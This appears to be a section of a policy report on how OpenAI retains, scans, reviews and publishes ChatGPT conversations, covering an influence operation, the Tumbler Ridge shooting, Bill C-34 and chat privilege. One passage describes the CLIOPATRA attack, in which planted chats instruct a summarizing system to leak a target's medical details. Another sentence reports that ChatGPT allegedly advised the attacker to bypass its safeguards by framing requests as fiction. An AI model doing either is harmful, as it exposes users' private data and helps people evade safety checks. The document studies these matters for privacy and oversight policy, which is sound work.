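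OpenAI suggests that the operator who rewrote ChatGPT's articles for the IUVM-linked website may also have been trying to avoid detection. Rewriting would make exact-text searches less useful, so investigators would depend more on descriptions like those in the Chinese user's reports. If an operator learned from that user's case and stopped uploading reports, OpenAI probably couldn't tell whether the operation had shut down.

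## How does OpenAI come to read a user's conversations?

OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations, checks them automatically and lets its staff read the ones that seem to break its rules. If they find something serious, investigators can go through the rest of the account. The company has described this general process in several documents but has not explained how it came across the Chinese user.

OpenAI also revises these documents often. The current versions are all newer than the user's two dated requests from October 2025, so some details may have been different then.

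### What does OpenAI store?

Under the 18 May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects whatever a user types or uploads, along with the user's IP address (a number that roughly shows where a connection comes from), the type of device and the time of each request. OpenAI directs everyone outside the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland to this policy, so it would normally cover someone in China. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, recorded a further revision on 11 September, mostly about advertising and the products Sora and Atlas. The rules on storage are nearly the same in the 24 August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

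How long OpenAI keeps a conversation depends on the account type and what the user does. The periods below come from the two privacy policies, OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (as it stood in November 2026), and OpenAI's undated developer documentation. The API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Type of use | How long OpenAI keeps the text |
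| --- | --- |
| Ordinary or archived chat | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days, or longer for security or legal reasons |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Chat in a banned account | No stated limit |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and similar workspaces | Depends on the organization's settings |
| API, by default | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse, though some features store data until the customer deletes it |
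| API with Zero Data Retention | Not after the request, with a few exceptions |

A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may still hold a copy for a month. Deleting an ordinary chat doesn't delete a file that the user has saved separately, so a status report uploaded as a file could outlast the conversation about it.

Business customers have separate contracts. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organizations can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. An organization's administrators can read its members' conversations. Only API customers that OpenAI has approved can use Zero Data Retention, so a covert operator would probably have trouble getting it.

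### What do the automated checks look for?

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated on 4 May, lists several kinds of automated check. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as harassment or fraud. Reasoning models, which reason before they answer as DeepSeek-R1 does, can take more account of context. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, and blocklists contain forbidden items, such as particular words or web addresses.

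These tools check prompts, uploads and the model's answers. OpenAI writes in an undated help page, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, that it typically responds to a problem by giving a warning or blocking the answer, and that it bans people for egregious behavior only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

A flag from one of these systems alerts OpenAI's staff, and the user may never know about it. ChatGPT's refusal to help with the plan against Takaichi, by contrast, was a reply to the user. OpenAI doesn't say whether a refusal makes a flag more likely.

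The plan would have been easier to flag than the status reports because it included a named target and fake email accounts. A status report can describe the same activity in official language, without insults or threats, so a simple classifier trained on abusive messages might miss it. A reasoning model would be more likely to identify the activity, but it might also flag a journalist working with a leaked copy of the report.

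### Who reads the flagged conversations?

On 26 February 2026, the day after OpenAI published the Chinese case, its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about how the company had handled the ChatGPT account of the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and staff had then reviewed it for violations and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025.

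OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, says that trained reviewers look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination. Both documents are mainly about violence, and OpenAI may use a different process to review an influence operation.

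Human review is necessary partly because automated checks make many mistakes when the thing they look for is rare. A classifier usually gives each text a score, and the company chooses the score above which a person should review it. Suppose that 10 in every million accounts belong to influence operators, and that a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other accounts. It would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts along with the nine operators, so over 99% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are made up, since OpenAI gives no error rates in these documents. A higher threshold would flag fewer innocent accounts but miss more operators. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess its thresholds for detecting violent activity.

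Access to conversations is not limited to flagged ones. On a help page from October 2026, OpenAI writes that authorized staff and outside contractors may access users' content for four purposes:

- investigating abuse or a security incident
- helping a user who asks for support, or fixing technical problems
- handling legal matters
- improving the models, unless the user has opted out

The company says it logs all such access, trains the people involved and gives them only what they need for their work. But outsiders can't check the logs, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people have access or how many conversations they read. It advises users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

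### From one conversation to a public report

The Intelligence and Investigations team handles the wider investigation of influence operations. Its members can compare conversations from different dates, which is how they could see that the plan and the later status report concerned the same campaign. The stored IP addresses, devices and times may help them link an account to other accounts or to a place. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI can also receive information from outside "security and safety partners".

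OpenAI doesn't say which rule the Chinese user broke. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for harassment, intimidation, impersonation or foreign election interference, and require approval for law enforcement or intelligence purposes. Read literally, this might mean a police officer needs permission to get help with even a harmless work report. The user's requests came under earlier versions of the policies. OpenAI revised them on 29 October 2025, around the time the user came back with the status report on Takaichi, so the refused request and the later one may have fallen under different versions.

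When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, but this doesn't always work. O'Leary acknowledged that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. The Chinese user could also have had another account or opened one since.

The privacy policy also lets OpenAI share information about a user's activity, within the law, with governments, "industry peers, or other third parties" if it decides "in our sole discretion" that the user has broken its rules. The policy doesn't specifically mention public threat reports.

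### What first drew attention to the account?

OpenAI hasn't said what flagged the account, when an employee first read the conversations, or whether the company left the account open on purpose after the refusal. The answers below are guesses based on OpenAI's general rules.

The refused plan was so explicit that it could easily have triggered the flag. The many status reports could have triggered it too. Investigators could also have searched stored conversations for names connected with earlier operations, such as the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", although it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI runs such searches. A tip from a social media platform seems less likely, because ChatGPT doesn't seem to have written the posts, so the platforms would have had little reason to connect them with a ChatGPT user.

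It's also unclear when anyone first read the conversations. OpenAI could have seen that the user "paused their inputs" after the refusal by watching in October, or worked it out much later from the timestamps of the stored messages. The earliest dated sign of the investigation is the set of view counts from 28 November.

Under its deletion rules, OpenAI would normally have erased the refused conversation by mid-November if the user had deleted it straight away. The company could still describe the plan in detail, so either the user never deleted the conversation, or OpenAI read it early or kept it longer for security or legal reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), a court order was forcing OpenAI to keep deleted chats at one point in 2025.

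The user's return at the end of October shows only that OpenAI had not blocked the account by then. The simplest explanation is that no employee had looked at it yet. Or an employee may have looked and decided that one refused request didn't justify a ban, which would fit the company's usual preference for warnings and blocked answers.

OpenAI might also have kept the account open to collect more reports, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offense that deserves a ban. That is only weak evidence against the possibility, because the post came later and mostly concerns violence.

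OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing the dates of the first flag, the first human review and the ban. That would reveal little about its methods, though it would show operators roughly how quickly the company reacts.

### Would summaries of everyone's chats have been enough?

A company can study how people use its chatbot without having staff read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five main steps:

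1. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts similar ones into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

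Analysts then see descriptions such as "help with debugging code" and the size of each group. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to rank highly in search engines, and banned them.

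Clio would probably have missed the Chinese user, because Anthropic designed it to discard any activity that involves only one or a few accounts. The status reports might have been grouped with many other conversations about editing official documents in Chinese, but the group's description would have left out the hashtag and the dissidents' names. Clio would have had a better chance if dozens of the operators had brought their reports to the same chatbot. Even then, investigators would have needed to read some of the original conversations to find details they could search for online.

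These summaries are also less private than they seem. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that made a local copy of Clio reveal details from a particular person's conversation. The hypothetical attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker submits many copies of a fake chat that mentions the known facts and instructs Clio's models to reveal the rest. There is one fewer copy than Clio's minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it.

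With artificial medical conversations, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right. The attack worked on fewer people when Clio processed more conversations. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, began letting outside researchers use it in a pilot program in August 2026. It reported that testers in an independent privacy audit could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit didn't consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might plant fake conversations. That objection seems fair, although nobody has shown the attack working on Anthropic's live system.

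### Can a company run a chatbot that it can't read?

OpenAI can technically read ChatGPT conversations because they are encrypted in transit and in storage but not end to end, according to DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy* (2026). With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock a message, so a messaging company sees scrambled text. Axios pointed out that a chatbot company is itself the recipient, because its model needs readable text to answer. This makes end-to-end encryption harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, though a chatbot can get close to it.

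One solution is confidential computing, in which a chip seals off part of its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The user's device first requests a signed statement from the chip of which software it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the software is the approved version, the device sends the conversation encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only inside the sealed memory.

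Apple runs some of its AI features on servers meant to keep users' data from the company. BGR's *ChatGPT Could Add A Major Privacy Feature, Starting With Temporary Chats* describes the Swiss company Proton's chatbot, Lumo, as having full end-to-end encryption. Users still need a way to check such promises. Tinfoil (2025), which sells private AI services and so has an interest in the question, argues that OpenAI would have to open its infrastructure to auditors and users.

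If ChatGPT had worked like this, without safety monitoring, the model could still have refused the plan against Takaichi. But OpenAI could not have read the status reports, and the public would probably not have heard about them. The user's colleagues may already have had this kind of privacy with their local models.

In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it hoped eventually to encrypt messages on users' own devices so that not even the company could read them. Automated systems would still look for misuse, but only serious cases would reach a small team. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the announcement, which gives threats to life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats as examples of such cases. This system could have caught the Chinese user only if it counted a report on harassment and fake accounts as serious misuse,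 and none of the examples clearly covers an influence operation.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a service for some business customers that checks related conversations together without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The customer either stores the conversations itself or holds the encryption keys. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity, and can use this to decide on a ban. The service doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

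At the time, Anthropic required business customers who wanted its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since planned a program that would let these customers keep the data on their own servers instead.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the practical challenges of safety checks that hide the text from staff. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer who can't see a conversation can't easily tell whether the system misread it. OpenAI's answer is that customers can choose to share the relevant text.

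Private Safety Processing might have been enough to get the Chinese user banned, since two weeks of related requests would have made the purpose fairly clear. But it would not have exposed the operation, because OpenAI's investigators would have seen only a label and a severity level, with no hashtag or website name to search for. The full alert would have gone to the customer, perhaps the police unit itself, which would have been unlikely to share the reports.

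## How private should chatbot logs be?

Chatbot logs should be private by default, with a few narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can check. The Chinese user's case is a good argument for exceptions, since the public would probably not know about the operation if OpenAI couldn't read what its users type. But OpenAI can read everyone else's chats too, including those of a dissident drafting an asylum claim, a journalist translating a leaked document or a patient asking about a lump.

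Dissidents' chatbot logs would be valuable to the user's unit. If Chinese police recruited someone at a chatbot company, as they allegedly did at a Western communications company, that person could look up what dissidents had written about their plans, families and health.

### Scanning, reading, reporting and publishing

Arguments about "monitoring" often run together four acts that do very different amounts of damage when they go wrong.

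| Act | Who learns what | What could justify it | What a mistake does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning | Software checks the text, usually without a person seeing it | A general need to catch abuse | Blocks a harmless request or sends it to a reviewer |
| Human reading | Staff or contractors read private text | A specific reason to suspect this account | Shows an innocent person's secrets to a stranger |
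| Telling the police | Officers learn who the user is and some of what they wrote | A danger the police can do something about | Brings officers to an innocent person's door |
| Publishing | Anyone can read it, including the user's enemies | A public interest that a private warning can't serve | Can't be undone |

Once OpenAI had seen the plan against Takaichi, it had good reason to read the rest of the user's account, but that didn't settle whether to tell the police. The local police were probably the user's colleagues, and American or Japanese officers couldn't have arrested anyone in a Chinese province. Publishing was more useful because it let the targets, the social networks and other researchers look for the operation's accounts.

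By contrast, the police may be able to stop a planned shooting, but a public report months later would come too late to help anyone.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. Five of the victims were students aged 12 or 13. The attacker also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

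OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". Staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police at the time, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). They decided against it because OpenAI referred users to police only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and staff saw no planning that met this threshold. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

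Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, the day before it published the Chinese case. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote to them that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

That is easy to say in hindsight, and outsiders can't check it without the chats. The looser criteria may also have existed before the attack, while the banned account was still in OpenAI's records, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine them "several months ago". O'Leary doesn't mention anyone going back over old bans. Any company that loosens its referral rules should review the accounts it has already banned, since its staff have already read some of the chats.

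Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The attacker had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so a warning might have given officers a reason to act, or they might only have added it to the file. The ban alone wasn't enough, because the attacker also used a second account.

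### Lawsuits and a bill in Canada

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California federal court on 21 September 2026. In the briefing *B.C. sues OpenAI*, cybersecurity writer Sharma (2026) counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but the company's leaders refused. OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of these cases when the briefing came out.

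The province relies first on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a patient who told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't know each of its hundreds of millions of users the way a therapist knows a patient. This is a good reason not to expect a company to notice every threat, but it is weaker here because employees had already reviewed the account.

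British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, told reporters that OpenAI has refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A company that handed over chats whenever a government asked would be much worse for everyone else, even if the refusal may look like a cover-up. The province can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce the attacker's chats.

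Limits on an outside investigation into how OpenAI handled the case are harder to defend. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is conducting such an investigation and ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canada's federal government had already introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which covers social media and large chatbots. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission that must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would apply when content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The danger need not be imminent, so the threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025.

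Chatbot companies would also have to disclose their referral criteria, if they have any, and how many referrals they made. The bill doesn't require them to search chats for harmful content, and Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* points out that it doesn't require them to report users either. On 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

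The referral rules probably wouldn't have covered the Chinese user, because the user's reports described harassment and deception but, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, no plan to kill or seriously injure anyone.

### Should companies report more users?

Niki Sharma wants changes to Canada's Criminal Code that would create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to tech companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks existing offenses and C-34 would be enough, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

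Others worry that companies will report too much. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that the bill's unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies a strong incentive to protect themselves by reporting users too readily. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, promoted the article.

The worry is reasonable, although the bill only calls for guidelines on referrals. The lawsuits probably give companies a stronger incentive to report users. A company that fails to report one attacker may face dozens of lawsuits, while a person who gets a needless visit from the police will rarely sue. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and most of those who write something alarming will never hurt anyone. Some are novelists, and some are in distress and may stop confiding in anyone if they expect the police to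 come. But a claim to be writing fiction doesn't show that a user is harmless. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction, according to The Canadian Press.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI looks for warning signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority who use its tools responsibly. It did neither very well in Tumbler Ridge, where its staff looked into a user's private account and the police still heard nothing until eight people were dead. A company that reads such chats should have a clear rule for what it does next. The new criteria are an improvement, but they still leave the decision to OpenAI.

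### How often do governments ask for chats?

Police can also come to OpenAI. The figures below come from the company's half-yearly reports and, for 2026, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account details, such as name and payment information | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and uploaded files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
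| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, but 146 is still tiny for a service of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and to only one of the ten emergency requests. The table excludes US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in that half-year.

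Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI requires American authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content. A subpoena is enough for account details. It may accept foreign legal process if this is consistent with American law and international human rights norms, among other conditions. A request from Chinese police for a dissident's chats would presumably fail that test. OpenAI also promises to tell users before it discloses their data, except where the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its report on government requests.

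The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that the law should require a warrant for access to chatbot conversations. There is a good case for this, because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. American courts have also sometimes held that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, though the Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in a 2018 case about phone location records.

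A warrant rule would have changed nothing in the Chinese case or in Tumbler Ridge, because it limits what the state can demand and OpenAI made its own decisions. Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches has the same gap. It covers intrusions "by the state", according to Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026). If companies volunteer enough information, the police will seldom need a warrant, so any warrant rule needs a companion rule on what companies may volunteer.

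### The New York Times and 20 million chats

In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

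The order therefore can't explain why OpenAI still had the Chinese user's plan, which dates from mid-October.

The newspapers also wanted to search the chats. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, with identifying details removed, under rules that limit who can see them. Removing names protects most people fairly well, but some people can still be identified from what they wrote. Someone who knew the province, the date and the hashtag might be able to work out who wrote the Chinese user's status report.

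Parties to smaller lawsuits can ask for chats too. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas through California courts and says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. It may refuse if the person asking could still get the chats directly from an opponent.

Deleting the chats is the surest protection against all these demands. If OpenAI erased everything after 30 days, there would be much less for police and litigants to request, or for a spy on its staff to steal. But investigators would also lose evidence. If nobody had flagged the plan against Takaichi within 30 days, investigators might have seen only the later status report.

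A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary chats after a month or two, unless the user wants to keep them, and to save flagged ones for longer. Many chats would still be stored, because many people want their old ones, but keeping ordinary chats would at least be the user's choice.

### Should chats with an AI be privileged?

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications, such as those with their lawyer, out of court. Altman has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

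American courts have so far applied existing rules. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a man charged with fraud had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write about his possible defense. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities.

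The same month, a court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court refused to make her hand over the material. It treated ChatGPT as a tool, like a word processor, and applied a separate rule that protects a party's preparations for a lawsuit. The two rulings, neither of which binds other courts, can be reconciled because the other case was mostly about whether a chatbot can stand in for a lawyer, while *Warner* was mostly about whether a litigant can keep her own notes private.

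The best argument for a new privilege is that people already confide in chatbots, and many of them can't afford a lawyer or a therapist. It seems unfair that the same worry is protected if a person can pay a professional to hear it and becomes evidence if they can't.

But lawyers and therapists owe duties in return. They need a license, they can lose it for revealing confidences, and after *Tarasoff* a therapist may have to act if a patient is dangerous. OpenAI already accepts some of these duties, since it refers certain users to the police. A therapist's duty of confidentiality would also limit how OpenAI could use chats for its own purposes. A therapist can't publish a report about a patient, even without the name, if readers could still identify the patient.

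A privilege would also help OpenAI as a defendant, because the chats are evidence against it in both the copyright case and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. A broad privilege could keep that evidence from the victims' families while OpenAI could still read it. If lawmakers create one, it should belong to the user, cover only conversations that resemble legal, medical or psychological advice, and bind the company as well as the courts. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime or fraud, and a similar exception would probably apply to much of what the Chinese user wrote.

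### Was it right to publish what the user wrote?

Publishing the status reports was probably justified, because they described a secret campaign against other people, who had a strong interest in knowing about it. Publication also gave Li Ying and others some confirmation of what they had been saying for years. Publishing a user's medical questions would have no such justification, even if the user were the same police officer.

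OpenAI limited the damage by withholding the user's identity and most of what they wrote. Superiors who know which campaigns each unit reported on may still be able to identify the user, who may have been a junior employee with little choice about the work. OpenAI does not discuss this risk.

A company that publishes a user's private text also investigates and judges the user, who gets no chance to reply. A newspaper that prints a leaked document does something similar, but it usually hasn't promised to protect the author's data, and it often asks the other side for comment. If OpenAI had mistaken a journalist with leaked reports for a police employee, it could have exposed the journalist's source. That risk is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the evidence before publication.

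Companies should also consider the targets, because each public account of a smear repeats it to new readers. OpenAI sensibly didn't name the two people whom operators had tied to the sex scandal alongside Wang Dan. Companies should also contact targets before publishing, when they can do so safely, to warn them and ask what they have seen.

### Rules that would still allow exposures

Companies should publish their criteria for when they read a flagged account, tell the police and write a public report. C-34 would require something like this for threats to life, and the same approach could cover covert harassment and influence operations. Someone running such a campaign would learn little from being told that planning one can lead to an investigation. The exact settings of the automated systems can stay secret.

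They should also publish numbers. OpenAI says it made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, but the same page has no figure for referrals about violence. A count of those referrals, and of how many turned out to be justified, would help show whether the new criteria are too loose or still too strict. Police would have to tell the company what they found, which they may be reluctant to do.

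Outside auditors could check a sample of the records showing which employees opened which chats and why. In a case like the Chinese user's, they could also compare the published account with the prompts. C-34 would let accredited researchers request some company data, but not the chats. This protects users but would prevent those researchers from checking OpenAI's evidence, which an auditor bound to secrecy could do without anyone releasing the chats.

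An auditor hired by OpenAI may be too friendly to the company, and one controlled by a government could give that government another way to get people's chats. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, has asked members of parliament to make the planned Digital Safety Commission more independent and to build rights protections into companies' safety plans, according to Schuler in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. An auditor of chatbot companies should be similarly independent and should see only the conversations needed to check a particular decision.

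Users should also be told when an employee has read their chats. OpenAI promises to notify users when a government requests their data, but not when its own staff read their chats. Immediate notice would give someone running a covert operation a chance to delete everything, and it could be dangerous in a case like Tumbler Ridge. When social media companies notify users of action on a flagged post, Bill C-34 would forbid them from mentioning a report to the police.

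Delayed notice avoids most of this. If reviewers clear an account, the company could tell its owner a few months later that someone read certain chats and found nothing wrong. A few operators would use these messages to learn what passes review, so the company should be able to withhold them while an investigation is open. Most of the messages would go to innocent people, who currently have no way of knowing that a stranger has read their chats.
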